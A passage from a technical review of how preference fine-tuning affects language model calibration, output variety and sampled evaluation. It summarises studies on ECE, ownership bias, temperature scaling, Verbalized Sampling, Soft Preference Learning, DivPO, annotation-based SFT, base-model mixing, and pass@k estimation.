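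Tuning raised the average ECE from 0.062 to 0.193, and the template raised it further to 0.220, so tuning accounts for over 80 percent of the increase. Both Gemma models have almost exactly the same error as a model that is always certain. The Llama models have about half that error, so the loss of calibration varies widely between developers.

The published ECE values probably cover only the chosen answer, although the paper describes an ECE calculated over all four options. On that measure, a model that was always certain would score only half the value in the last column, and every tuned model's published value with the template is higher than that. The study also compares base models with finished ones, so it can't separate the effects of preference fine-tuning from those of SFT.

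The researchers then tested whether models are more confident in their own answers. They showed each model a question with a proposed answer, placed in either the assistant's message or the user's, and asked for its confidence. Confidence was higher when the answer was in the assistant's message, by an average of 16 points with P(True), 18 with percentages and 27 with verbal ratings. Each model judged all four options in turn, so its four confidences should have summed to 100 percent. They summed to between 198 and 315 percent, depending on the method, when the answers were in the assistant's message, and to between 135 and 243 percent when they were in the user's.

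Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this an ownership bias. Sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with users, would have had the opposite effect, making the models more confident in the user's answers. However, the models hadn't chosen most of these answers, because the researchers inserted every option, not just the ones the model favoured. The effect therefore comes from where the answer appears in the conversation. The prompts also differed slightly in wording (such as "your answer" versus "the answer"), which may explain part of the gap.

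The finding suggests a simple repair: copying a model's answer into a user message before asking how likely it is to be right. This lowered ECE by an average of 10 to 26 points, depending on the method. GPT-5.2 showed the same bias, with confidence 8 to 22 points higher for answers in the assistant's message.

### How far the harm depends on the method

Oh and Hwang (2024), in *Does Alignment Tuning Really Break LLMs' Internal Confidence?*, found cases in which tuning lowered the ECE when they scored each option by the total log-probability of its full text. One was OLMo-7B on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. They then tried scoring each option by its least likely token, so that wording shared between options mattered less, and scoring only the option letters. They also replaced ECE with static calibration error, which checks the probabilities of all options instead of only the chosen one.

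With option letters and the stricter error measure, tuning made calibration worse for every model on every task. With the least likely token, it improved calibration in four cases, by 1 to 6 percent. Oh and Hwang conclude that tuning harms calibration under strict conditions. These conditions are sensible because overlapping wording and ignored options can both hide errors. But the ordinary ECE matters to someone who sees only a model's chosen answer, and by that measure tuning usually, but not always, harms calibration.

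Results on stated confidence conflict more sharply. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested six tuned models as content moderators on about 1,400 items from seven safety datasets. Each model decided whether to flag an item and rated its confidence from 1 to 10. The ratings were better calibrated than the token probabilities in all six models. OLMo-2-7B, for example, had an ECE of 0.040 with ratings and 0.127 with token probabilities. But Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found very poor calibration when they asked for percentages, with an ECE of 0.51 for Llama 3.1 8B in chat format.

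The two studies measured different things. Hu's models rated only the decision they had made, while Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' models rated all four options separately, including the three wrong ones. A model that assigns 90 percent to everything does reasonably well on Hu's test if it is usually right, but terribly on the other.

Hu also measured how well each kind of confidence ranks a model's decisions from most to least reliable. Token probabilities ranked decisions best for all six models, although their ECE was higher than that of the ratings. Agreement among five samples did worst for five models and practically tied for worst in the other. With two options and five samples, the majority share can only be 60, 80 or 100 percent, and a concentrated model will give the same verdict all five times on most items, right or wrong.

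### Why base models are calibrated on meaning

We should expect a base model's next-token probabilities to be calibrated, because pretraining rewards calibration at that level. But the pretraining objective doesn't refer to the meaning of whole answers, which can be worded in many ways. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) gives a three-step argument for why calibration on meaning can arise anyway.

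Nakkiran and colleagues begin by linking calibration to the training loss. Suppose that on some set of questions with two possible answers, a model gives its preferred answer 70 percent of the probability but is right only 60 percent of the time. Its average loss is 1.00 bits, and lowering the 70 percent to 60 would reduce it to 0.97 bits. They prove that, in general, a model is calibrated on meaning exactly when raising or lowering the probability of all wordings of its preferred answer, according to its confidence, would not reduce its loss.

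The next assumption is that pretraining finds every such improvement that is easy for the network to learn. It is plausible but not established, because theorists have proved related but weaker statements.

The last step is to determine when the improvement is easy. A model writes one token at a time, so to make "Paris" less likely in all its wordings, it must adjust the probabilities from the first token. To do this, it must estimate how likely it is to end up at Paris before it has written anything. If the network can compute such estimates throughout the answer, a small addition to it can provably make the adjustment.

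The theory therefore predicts good calibration for base models that answer directly. It doesn't predict good calibration when a model reasons at length first, because the model often can't predict where its reasoning will lead, or when a model is trained on rewards. In the example, a reward of 1 for each correct answer, as in RLVR, averages 0.54 when the model gives its preferred answer 70 percent of the time. Lowering that rate to the calibrated 60 percent reduces the average reward to 0.52, while raising it to 100 percent increases the average to 0.60. RLHF pushes toward certainty in the same way, for example when it amplifies a majority preference.

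To test these predictions, Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 experiments on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using two sets of mathematics problems and two of factual questions. For each question, they gave the model five worked examples and sampled 50 answers at T = 1. A program or another language model grouped the answers by meaning. They took the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence, and counted the model as right if that group matched the correct answer.

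Nearly all base models that answered in a word or a sentence were well calibrated, and small ones were as well calibrated as large ones. Many tuned models weren't, and most of those were overconfident. When Mistral 7B was tuned with SFT, it was much better calibrated than the version that had also gone through DPO. This fits the theory, because SFT uses the same loss as pretraining.

Long reasoning disrupted calibration on mathematics and made base models underconfident. On GSM8K, the most common answer was almost always right even when it made up only a modest share of the samples. Tuned models that reasoned first were underconfident on GSM8K and overconfident on the harder problem set. The theory explains why calibration is no longer guaranteed in these cases, but it doesn't predict whether a model will be overconfident or underconfident.

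The researchers also tested the last step of the argument directly. They trained small add-ons to Qwen2.5 base models to predict, from the question alone, how the model's own answers would be distributed. The settings where this prediction was accurate were also the ones with good calibration. The test covered 15 combinations of model size and answer style. Most of the poorly calibrated ones involved long reasoning, so another effect of reasoning could produce the same pattern.

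### Collapse onto one option, or confusion with format?

People rarely train a chat model to be certain about exam questions, so its overconfidence on them must spread from other training. Xiao and colleagues attribute it to preference collapse. They argue that a model trained to favour one answer of a pair too strongly will also favour one of the options A to D too strongly, whether or not that option is right. Their calibration plots show the overconfidence but don't test how it spreads.

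He, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models Under the Multiple-Choice Setting*, ran a test that does. They separate uncertainty about the answer from uncertainty about the format:

P(response) = P(answer, given the format) × P(format).

Suppose a base model begins its response with an option letter only 20 percent of the time, and when it does, it chooses A 70 percent of the time. The probability of A is then 14 percent, and the model looks underconfident. Worked examples in the prompt, or an opening bracket before the letter, make the model answer with a letter, and its probabilities among the letters are well calibrated. Tuning makes models more likely to begin with a letter, which is harmless, but it also changes their probabilities among the letters.

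To separate these effects, He and colleagues trained LLaMA 7B on a trivial task, picking the option that contained a given word, and then tested it on MMLU. In one DPO run, both answers in each pair gave the same option, but the preferred one read "(A)" and the rejected one "It's (A)". This hardly changed the model's confidence or calibration on MMLU. In another run, the two answers had the same format but gave different options, and the model became severely overconfident on MMLU, the worst result of all the runs. SFT on the choice also caused overconfidence, but SFT on the format alone didn't.

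Near-certainty is appropriate on a task this easy, but the trained model seems to have carried it over to questions much harder for it. This supports and extends the collapse explanation. Training on format preferences would do little harm, but ordinary preference pairs differ in both content and format, so the training changes both kinds of uncertainty together. He and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet shown how to separate the two in open-ended conversation.

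They also followed two models through their training stages. In a model built on Mistral 7B, confidence stayed flat during SFT and rose sharply during DPO. Nakkiran and colleagues found the same pattern in this line of training using sampled answers, so the result doesn't depend on one way of measuring confidence. In a model built on LLaMA 7B, confidence rose during both SFT and reinforcement learning. As with the loss of variety, preference fine-tuning often causes much of the harm to calibration but isn't always the only cause.

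Reward models may be another cause of stated confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite evidence that these models often give higher scores to confident responses, whether or not they are correct, which would train a model to sound sure.

### Repair by further training

Xiao and colleagues propose calibration-aware fine-tuning, a short extra round of training on multiple-choice questions with known answers. They trained on 3,000 questions from three benchmarks, then tested on other questions from those benchmarks and on ARC-Challenge, which was not used in training. The table compares their method with using a single temperature chosen to minimise the ECE on a validation set. ECE is given in percentage points.

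| Model | Before | One temperature | Fine-tuning | New benchmark: before | One temperature | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 19.5 | 11.3 | 2.4 | 12.1 | 6.8 | 6.9 |
| Vicuna-7B | 14.2 | 6.0 | 3.8 | 8.5 | 2.2 | 3.3 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 15.6 | 6.7 | 5.4 | 13.3 | 11.6 | 2.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 20.1 | 8.0 | 6.5 | 13.2 | 9.9 | 4.2 |

On familiar benchmarks, fine-tuning reduced the ECE from 14–20 points to 2–7, and every model had a lower ECE with fine-tuning than with an adjusted temperature. On the new benchmark, fine-tuning gave a far lower ECE than adjusting the temperature for two models and a slightly higher one for the other two. For all four models on the familiar benchmarks, adjusting the temperature gave a lower class-wise ECE, which checks the probabilities of A, B, C and D separately. The researchers had chosen these models for their poor calibration, so others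 may have less to gain.

The training loss in this method is the negative log-probability of the correct letter, the same kind of loss as in pretraining and SFT. Adding an explicit penalty for calibration error made little difference. Nakkiran and colleagues' theory would predict this, because a loss that punishes misplaced confidence should restore calibration by itself. The models also kept most of the benefits of preference training. A GPT-4 judge preferred the repaired model's responses to the original's in 46 to 62 percent of comparisons.

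High accuracy and good calibration still don't always go together. A variant that also trained on the text of the questions raised the Llama model's accuracy on the familiar benchmarks from 62 to 83 percent, but left an ECE of 9 points even with the penalty. When the researchers trained on the penalty alone, ECE fell almost to zero, but accuracy fell to 25 percent, the level of random guessing. They argue that below some threshold of accuracy a model can become perfectly calibrated without losing accuracy, and that above it there is a trade-off between the two. They can't say where the threshold lies for a real model.

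### What one temperature can't repair

In Hu's benchmark, all six models were overconfident, and the best temperature for calibrating their confidence ranged from 2.7 to 9.0. Hu fitted each temperature on half of the items and measured the expected calibration error (ECE) on the other half, over 20 random splits.

| Model | Fitted T | ECE before | ECE after | A confidence of 99.9% becomes | Wrong decisions, before and after |
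|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 2.7 | 0.125 | 0.048 | 93% | 32.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 5.7 | 0.198 | 0.035 | 77% | 25.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 5.9 | 0.125 | 0.038 | 76% | 13.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.2 | 0.169 | 0.037 | 75% | 17.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.1 | 0.194 | 0.051 | 70% | 20.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.0 | 0.368 | 0.118 | 68% | 46.4% |

Temperature scaling takes little compute and greatly reduces calibration error, but it changes no decisions, because dividing two scores by the same number leaves the higher one higher. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85 percent of harmless content, and after the correction it still flags the same 85 percent, with less confidence. Its ECE remained at 0.118 because its confidence was about right on harmful items and far too high on harmless ones, and a single temperature reduces both. Subtracting a constant from the score for flagging could correct this bias, because it can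 move an item across the 50 percent line.

Adjusting the temperature also doesn't help decide which items a person should check, because with two options it keeps all items in the same order of confidence, so the reviewer would receive the same ones. If a reviewer takes the half of the items on which Gemma-2-9B is least confident, the error rate on the rest falls from 17.3 to 8.4 percent. For OLMo-2-7B it falls only from 32.2 to 24.7 percent, although OLMo started with one of the lowest ECEs.

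With more than two options, changing the temperature keeps the order of the answers to each question but can change how the questions rank by confidence. Suppose a model gives one question's options 72, 10, 9 and 9 percent, and another's 52 and 48 percent with practically nothing on the rest. At T = 2, the top answers have 48 and 51 percent, so the model is now more confident on the second question. Temperature can therefore affect which of these questions go to review, but it isn't designed to improve that choice.

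The best temperature also varies between tasks for the same model. OLMo-2-7B's ECE was 0.039 on one of the safety datasets and 0.446 on another, where it missed 94 percent of harmful items, so no single correction suits both. He et al. tried to fit a temperature for Llama-2-Chat 70B on each of seven tasks, using only five examples per task. On some tasks the fitted value made calibration worse than no correction, because accuracy on five questions poorly predicts overall accuracy. The fixed value of 2.5 from Kadavath et al. was a strong alternative, though the best values differed widely.

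A method from He and colleagues did better by choosing the temperature that brought the tuned model's probabilities closest to those of its base model. It doesn't require knowing the correct answers, and it was the only method they tried that improved calibration on every task. It does require access to a base model that is well calibrated on the task, which users of most commercial models don't have.

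### Reading confidence is not writing text

In Hu's test, the models wrote their verdicts by greedy decoding, and the temperature then rescaled only the scores of the two options. There were no unsuitable tokens for it to make more likely. A fitted temperature of 2.5 or 9 is therefore not a recommended setting for generating text. Sampling text at T = 9 would draw from the whole vocabulary and produce noise.

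The two uses of temperature overlap when confidence is measured by agreement among samples, because the sampling temperature then changes the measured confidence. Suppose a one-token answer has a probability of 70 percent and the only alternative has 30 percent. The first answer appears in about 70 percent of samples at T = 1, 84 percent at T = 0.5, 60 percent at T = 2, and all samples under greedy decoding. It remains the most common answer in each case and is just as likely to be right. Sampling at a low temperature can therefore make a calibrated model look overconfident, while a higher temperature can hide overconfidence. Nakkiran and colleagues avoid both errors by sampling at T = 1, which leaves the model's own distribution unchanged.

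With some commercial models, users also can't rescale the token probabilities with a fitted temperature, because the interface hides them. OpenAI hides those of GPT-5.4-mini, a reasoning model, so Hu could report only its verdicts and stated confidence. Users can still compare samples or ask the model for its confidence, preferably after moving its answer into a user message.

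## Recovering variety by prompting and training

Raising the temperature recovers little useful variety in a tuned model, so other methods are meant to vary the whole answer. Users can ask for several answers at once, and developers can change the training objective or data. Anyone with the weights of both the tuned model and its base model can use the base model to generate some of the words.

### Asking for several answers at once

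Suppose a tuned model tells the same joke 95 percent of the time when asked for a joke about coffee. Twenty separate requests will produce that joke about 19 times. If a user asks for twenty jokes in one message, the model generates each joke with the earlier ones in context. A repetitive list is an unlikely reply, so the most likely list is varied even though the most likely single joke stays the same. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) gives an extreme example. Separate requests for one travel destination always returned the same place at T = 0.2 and at most two places at T = 1, but a single request for a distribution of destinations produced a wide spread.

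Brainstorming first is another way to vary ideas and not just words. *Gacha Decoding* (2026) describes a two-step version in which the model writes a plan at T = 1.2 and then turns it into a full answer at the default temperature. The higher temperature applies only to the plan, where a stray word probably does less harm than in the finished text.

Zhang and colleagues propose Verbalized Sampling, a prompting method in which the user asks a model for several answers and their probabilities. Their standard prompt requests five responses, sampled at random either from the full distribution or from its tails, where each response has a probability below 10 percent. Lowering that threshold in the prompt makes the answers more varied, so users can adjust it instead of temperature.

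They argue that a collapsed model gives its most likely reply to every request, but that what this reply contains depends on the request. A request for one joke gets the most typical joke. A request for a list gets different jokes but no indication of how common each should be, and a request for jokes with probabilities can get an approximation of the base model's own distribution. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet listed US states with probabilities. The probabilities, averaged over ten trials, were close to the states' shares of mentions in a large pretraining corpus, with a KL divergence of 0.12.

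The proof of this argument shows only that a fixed list with probabilities could match the base model's distribution, while a fixed list without them can't unless that distribution is uniform. It doesn't show that a tuned model will write the matching list. A list of five stories also can't represent all the stories a base model might tell.

### What the prompts gain and cost

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on poems, stories and jokes, collecting 30 answers to each prompt. They measured variety as the average distance in meaning between answers, on a scale from 0 to 100, and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet grade quality. The table shows their scores averaged over nine models for poems and stories and ten for jokes, with variety first in each cell and quality second.

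| Task | One answer per request | Five answers per request | Five answers with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4, 61.9 | 18.3, 61.2 | 21.9, 61.0 |
| Stories | 22.3, 59.7 | 29.6, 56.9 | 34.7, 56.5 |
| Jokes | 30.0, 84.0 | 57.5, 83.9 | 62.5, 82.8 |

Verbalized Sampling multiplied variety by 1.6 to 2.1, but asking for a plain list achieved 59 to 85 percent of that gain at about the same quality. The effect on quality varied by model. Quality scores for poems fell from 48.7 to 41.5 for Llama 3.1 70B, stayed at 77.0 for OpenAI's o3, and rose from 60.6 to 69.7 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which graded its own poems.

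People rated pairs of answers from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), and their ratings also showed that the method helps. For jokes, the average rating rose from 1.83 with single requests to 2.93 with a list and 3.01 with probabilities. For stories, the list made almost no difference (2.74 and 2.76), while probabilities raised the rating to 3.06.

*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found less benefit from Verbalized Sampling on simple questions with many correct answers. When GPT-4o could give up to 50 answers, a plain request for all of them covered 89.8 percent of the possibilities. Adding probabilities to that request lowered coverage to 84.3 percent, and the original Verbalized Sampling prompt reached only 68.6 percent. For Llama 8B, the same three prompts covered 88.6, 89.8 and 79.2 percent.

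The probabilities that models state in Verbalized Sampling may contribute little to its benefit. Zhang and colleagues also had models play people deciding how much to donate to a charity, and compared the simulated donations with real ones. They measured the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, where 0 is a perfect match. GPT-4.1 scored 0.373 with single replies and 0.308 with a list. With Verbalized Sampling, it scored 0.243 when the program picked among the candidate replies according to their stated probabilities, and 0.211 when the program ignored the probabilities and picked at random. Random picking also did better for GPT-4.1-mini, both Gemini models and Claude 4 Sonnet. The comparison is imperfect because the models chose how many candidates to write in the random version and always wrote five in the other. Still, it suggests that much of the benefit comes from inviting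 unusual answers, regardless of the probabilities the model gives them.

Verbalized Sampling is also slower and more expensive for someone who needs only one answer, since the model has to write five. Asking for too many answers at once lowers their quality.

### Does model size help?

According to Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 1.5 to 2 times as much variety from the method as the smaller GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their detailed scores support this only for poems. With the basic prompt, the smaller models gained slightly more on stories (11.4 points against 10.7) and jokes (37.1 against 35.0). But the larger models lost less quality on all three tasks.

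In tests on the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model, the base model's poems scored 45.4 for variety. With single requests, the score fell to 20.8 after SFT and 10.8 after preference fine-tuning with DPO. With Verbalized Sampling, it was about 30 after both stages, roughly two thirds of the base model's score. DPO therefore reduced the variety of the model's replies to single requests much more than the range of poems it could write.

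But prompting doesn't recover all the lost variety. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani and colleagues, 2026) compared base and tuned models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each model wrote stories beginning "Once upon a time". A judge model then labelled eight features of each story, such as its location, genre and main character's name, and the researchers calculated the entropy of the labels.

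Stories became more varied with model size in base models but less varied in tuned models. Tuned models still wrote substantially less varied stories than base models when prompted to brainstorm or to write several stories at once. Under these prompts, larger tuned models still wrote less varied stories than smaller ones, except in the Llama models asked for several stories, where variety stayed roughly constant across sizes. Springer and colleagues suggest that larger models fit the narrow tuning data more closely. In their own experiments, models that fitted the SFT data better wrote less varied text, as did models trained on more SFT examples.

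### A separate weight for entropy

The KL penalty in preference training rewards variety and closeness to the starting model with the same weight, β. Slocum and colleagues give the entropy part its own weight, written λ here. Their method, Soft Preference Learning, maximises

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − λ Σ π(y) ln π(y) + β Σ π(y) ln π0(y).

The middle term is the entropy part, and setting λ equal to β gives the ordinary objective. Merging the sums as before gives

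J(π) = −λ Σ π(y) ln[π(y) / (π0(y)^(β/λ) exp(r(y)/λ))],

so the optimum is proportional to π0^(β/λ) exp(r/λ). This equals [π0 exp(r/β)]^(β/λ), which is the ordinary optimum raised to the power β/λ. The new weight therefore acts as a temperature of λ/β on whole answers.

If two answers, A and B, start out equally likely, 60 percent of raters prefer A, and β = 0.1, the ordinary optimum gives A 98.3 percent of the time. That share falls to 88.4 percent with λ = 0.2, 69.2 percent with λ = 0.5, and 60 percent with λ = 1, which matches the raters' preferences.

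The best answers remain the most likely at any whole-answer temperature, but most samples can still be bad. Suppose one good answer has half the probability and a million bad ones share the rest equally. At a whole-answer temperature of 2, the good answer still ranks first, but 99.9 percent of samples are bad.

The trained models didn't fail in this way. Even at λ/β = 11, their text was mostly readable, though worse than at lower settings. They probably avoid the failure because they never reach the optimum. Slocum and colleagues train with a variant of DPO in which a larger λ leads to a smaller gap between the preferred and the rejected answer. The loss compares only answers that appear in the preference data, so it does little to make gibberish more likely.

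Researchers tested Soft Preference Learning by training a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on Anthropic's preference data and sampling 16 answers to each of 500 prompts. They paired each of three measures of variety with each of three measures of quality. In all nine pairings, Soft Preference Learning gave a better trade-off between variety and quality than DPO with a raised token temperature. In six, it also beat DPO with top-k, top-p or min-p sampling.

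Soft Preference Learning helps with mathematics only when problems are hard and the model has many attempts. Ordinary DPO did best on easy and medium problems. The hard problems in GSM8K were those for which another Mistral model needed more than 64 attempts to find an answer. On these, Soft Preference Learning solved 10 percent more problems than DPO within 128 attempts, and 4 percent more than DPO at a higher token temperature. It needed 84 attempts to match DPO's result at 128.

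This pattern follows from the arithmetic of repeated attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, at least one of N succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. Raising p from 0.5 to 1 percent on a hard problem increases the chance of success in 128 attempts from 47 to 72 percent. Lowering p from 60 to 50 percent on an easy problem makes almost no difference over 128 attempts, but it reduces the chance of success by ten percentage points for a user who asks once.

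Soft Preference Learning also reduced overconfidence. With λ somewhat above β, the models were better calibrated on multiple-choice questions than the SFT model they started from, and about as accurate as the DPO model. This fits the view that preference collapse causes overconfidence, since the same change restored both variety and calibration.

### Choosing preference pairs for variety

Developers can also keep the DPO loss and change the training pairs. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (DivPO; Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) samples many answers to each prompt and scores them with a reward model. DPO usually contrasts the highest-scoring answer with the lowest. DivPO instead prefers the most unusual answer in a band of high scores and rejects the most ordinary one in a band of low scores. With scores from 0 to 10 and a band of 30 percent, the preferred answer comes from those scoring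 at least 7 and the rejected one from those scoring at most 3.

The probability a model assigns to an answer is a simple measure of how unusual the answer is. Training then favours rare good answers over common poor ones, which counteracts any bias in the ratings toward typical text.

Lanchantin and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B for five words that could appear in a story with a given title. With a band of 30 percent, DivPO produced 74.6 percent more distinct words than DPO, but the reward model's score was 6.4 percent lower. The original Llama model then wrote full stories from these words. Stories from DivPO's words contained 15 percent more distinct words than stories from DPO's, and their score was 2 percent lower. The distinct word counts don't measure how much the plots differed.

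DivPO had its largest effect when the model had to invent people. Among 10,000 samples, 54.1 percent of names, cities and occupations were distinct after DivPO, compared with 8.5 percent after DPO on the model's latest outputs, at about the same quality. But the reward in this task came from an automatic check of the output format, so the task resembles RLVR more than training on human preferences. All valid answers received the same reward, so DivPO could choose the rarest without lowering the reward.

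### Keeping the base model's variety

Springer and colleagues try to prevent the loss of variety by separating what a text is about from how the model writes it. Before pretraining, another model tags each passage with features such as its topic, location and characters. The new model learns to predict both tags and text. During SFT, each example contains a prompt, tags and a response, but the training loss ignores the tags, so the model isn't directly taught to prefer the narrow range of topics in the examples. Given a prompt, the finished model writes tags and then a response that fits them.

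| Model size | Base model | Ordinary SFT | SFT with annotations | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 8.24 | 6.86 | 7.87 | 73% |
| 1B | 8.47 | 6.64 | 7.67 | 56% |
| 2.5B | 8.56 | 6.88 | 8.30 | 85% |

The scores are the average entropy of the story labels. Accuracy on reasoning and knowledge benchmarks stayed within about 1.5 points of ordinary SFT at every size. However, the tags must be present at each stage. When the 2.5-billion-parameter model answered without writing them first, its score fell to 7.01. Adding tags only during SFT gave the 1-billion-parameter model a score of 7.06, so a developer can't apply the full method to an existing base model.

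The results also cover only SFT. Preference training rewards the whole output, so if raters prefer some topics, it could narrow the range of tags unless developers shield them again. Nobody knows yet whether the method would still work after preference training or at the size of current commercial models.

*Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for combining a base model's variety with its tuned version's quality. The method switches between the two models during generation and needs no new training. Ten answers from the base version of Llama 3 8B fell into about 8.1 groups with different meanings, compared with 2.6 for the tuned version, but a reward model scored the base model's answers 1.28 for quality and the tuned model's 7.62.

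Under their best rule, if the tuned model's most likely next token is punctuation or formatting, the tuned model writes it. Otherwise, the base model writes the next word if its own most likely token has a probability below a threshold, and the tuned model writes it if not. Raising the threshold gives the base model more of the text. Yang and colleagues had narrowed the output by letting a small tuned model supply words wherever a base model was uncertain. This rule does the reverse, using the base model at the uncertain points so that the text can continue in different ways.

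Wang and colleagues report a 21.3 percent joint improvement in variety and quality over the strongest alternatives that need no training. In a separate test on Llama 3.1 70B, they matched the quality of min-p sampling, and 15 percent of comparisons between their method's answers fell in the range they count as genuinely diverse, compared with 8 percent for min-p and 5 percent for top-p.

Four expert raters found the combined model's answers more varied than the tuned model's in 79 percent of comparisons on one set of prompts and 64 percent on another. They also rated its answers higher for quality, at 4.04 out of 5 against 2.83 on the first set. A reward model had scored the two as nearly equal, so the raters either noticed something its scores didn't capture or liked the variety itself.

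The choice of switching rule matters less than mixing the models. Switching at random scored 0.451 on the main summary measure, close to the best rule's 0.474, although it mostly varied the wording. Combining two tuned models scored only 0.014.

This method requires both models to process the text, which roughly doubles the computation per token when the models are the same size. High thresholds also make answers more likely to end too early. The base model has had no safety training, and Wang and colleagues advise using content filters because more varied output could include more harmful text.

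*Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) permanently combines the base and tuned models by copying some of the base model's layers back into the tuned one. On open-ended questions, this increased the range of correct answers in three model families while keeping most answers correct. It also worked together with Verbalized Sampling, which suggests that prompting and copying layers recover partly different kinds of variety.

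### When variety is wanted

*Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (2025) argues that the kind of variety worth measuring depends on the task, and that sameness is desirable in some tasks. For example, a user who asks for story ideas wants different plots, so changing only the character names is of little use, while the answer to 17 × 24 should always be 408.

Questions of opinion need a different kind of variety. In an example from Slocum and colleagues, people choose among four ways to reduce income inequality, with 55, 20, 15 and 10 percent support. A collapsed model that always gives the most popular option hides the other views. A plain list of all four shows the range of opinion but suggests equal support. Accurate probabilities would be most useful to a researcher simulating a survey, because the answers should match the actual shares. For a single user, one answer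 that describes the disagreement might be better.

Even in mathematics, users may want varied methods of reaching the same correct result. If a model tries the same failed approach to a geometry problem a hundred times, the extra attempts are useless. *PRISM* (2026) trains models to vary their answers on demand, and reports that this preserves variety during later reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, where automatic checks usually supply the reward. Springer and colleagues suggest that their tags could name a proof strategy, so that the model varies its approach but not its answer, but they haven't tested this.

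## Evaluations that sample a model

A model's benchmark score depends on how many answers an evaluator samples for each question and how the evaluator combines them. Preference fine-tuning changes how much those answers differ, so two evaluators who sample or combine answers differently can rank the same base and tuned models in opposite orders on the same questions.

### What each protocol measures

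Suppose that a share p of a model's sampled answers to a question are correct. Evaluators commonly use four protocols:

- Greedy accuracy scores the one answer that greedy decoding produces. That answer can be right when p is low or wrong when p is high, because the most likely token at each step needn't lead to the most likely final answer.
- Mean accuracy averages the scores of several samples, which estimates p.
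- Majority vote scores the most common final answer. With many samples, it is right whenever the correct answer is more common than every individual wrong one.
- Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k samples is correct, 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Suppose a base model solves each problem 30 percent of the time, while a tuned model always solves 40 percent of the problems and never solves the rest.

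| Protocol | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy accuracy | anywhere from 0 to 100% | 40% |
| Mean accuracy (pass@1) | 30% | 40% |
| Majority vote, many samples | anywhere from 0 to 100% | 40% |
| Pass@2 | 51% | 40% |
| Pass@16 | 99.7% | 40% |

The tuned model leads on a single attempt, so it is the better choice for someone who asks once. The base model leads from the second attempt on, which makes it better for someone with a program that can check 16 attempts. If the answer is chosen by vote instead, the base model's accuracy depends on how its mistakes are distributed. As samples are added, accuracy approaches 100 percent if the mistakes are scattered over many wrong answers, but it approaches zero if one wrong answer to each problem takes 40 percent of the samples.

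### Estimating pass@k

The obvious way to measure pass@k is to draw k answers per problem and see whether any is correct, but the result is noisy. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, introduced the estimator that most researchers now use. It takes n samples per problem, with n at least k, and counts the correct ones, c. The estimate for that problem is

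pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k samples that contain no correct answer. The evaluator then averages the estimates over the problems.

Substituting the observed success rate c/n for p in 1 − (1 − p)^k underestimates pass@k on average. With 2 correct answers among 20, for example, it gives a pass@10 of 65.1 percent, while the unbiased estimator gives 76.3 percent.

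The n samples must be independent attempts at the whole task. Jiang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pass@k*, warn against using the number of unit tests as n. A program that passes 4 of its 10 tests would then get a pass@5 of 97.6 percent, even though it is one failed attempt. In their small pilot on five real software tasks, a coding agent passed 80 percent of the hidden tests on average but fully resolved only one task.

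The best temperature also depends on k. Chen and colleagues studied Codex, a GPT model that OpenAI had trained further on public code without preference training. For a version with 679 million parameters, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. The higher temperature helps with a hundred attempts because it makes them more varied, while a single attempt should be the model's best guess. Using one temperature for all k therefore lowers the model's score at some values of k.

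### When more samples stop helping

If a model answers a question correctly with probability p, its average score over k independent samples has a variance of p(1 − p)/k. The variance is largest at p = 0.5 and falls to zero as p approaches 0 or 1, so taking more samples doesn't reduce it when the model always gets the question right or always gets it wrong.

Which questions are in the benchmark is a matter of chance too. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats them as a random draw from a larger population of possible questions. For N questions, the variance of the overall score is

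(Var(p) + E[p(1 − p)] / k) / N.

Var(p) is the variance between questions, which comes from their differing difficulty. E[p(1 − p)] is the average variance within a question. Extra samples reduce only the second term, while extra questions reduce both.

The two models in the example are at opposite extremes. On 100 questions, the base model has no variance between questions and 0.21 within them, so its standard error is 4.6 points with one sample per question and 1.1 points with 16. The tuned model has a variance of 0.24 between questions and none within them, so its standard error is 4.9 points however many samples the evaluator draws. If only those 100 questions matter, one sample per question gives the tuned model's exact score. If the questions represent a wider range of problems, the evaluator can make the estimate more precise only by adding questions.

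Some tuned models come close to this extreme. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) asked twenty models to choose between two legitimate courses of action in 225 scenarios, and repeated each scenario at least 30 times at T = 0. The typical model repeated its choice in a given scenario 99.5 percent of the time. Thirty runs gave 6,750 responses per model, but they carried about as much information as 227 independent responses.

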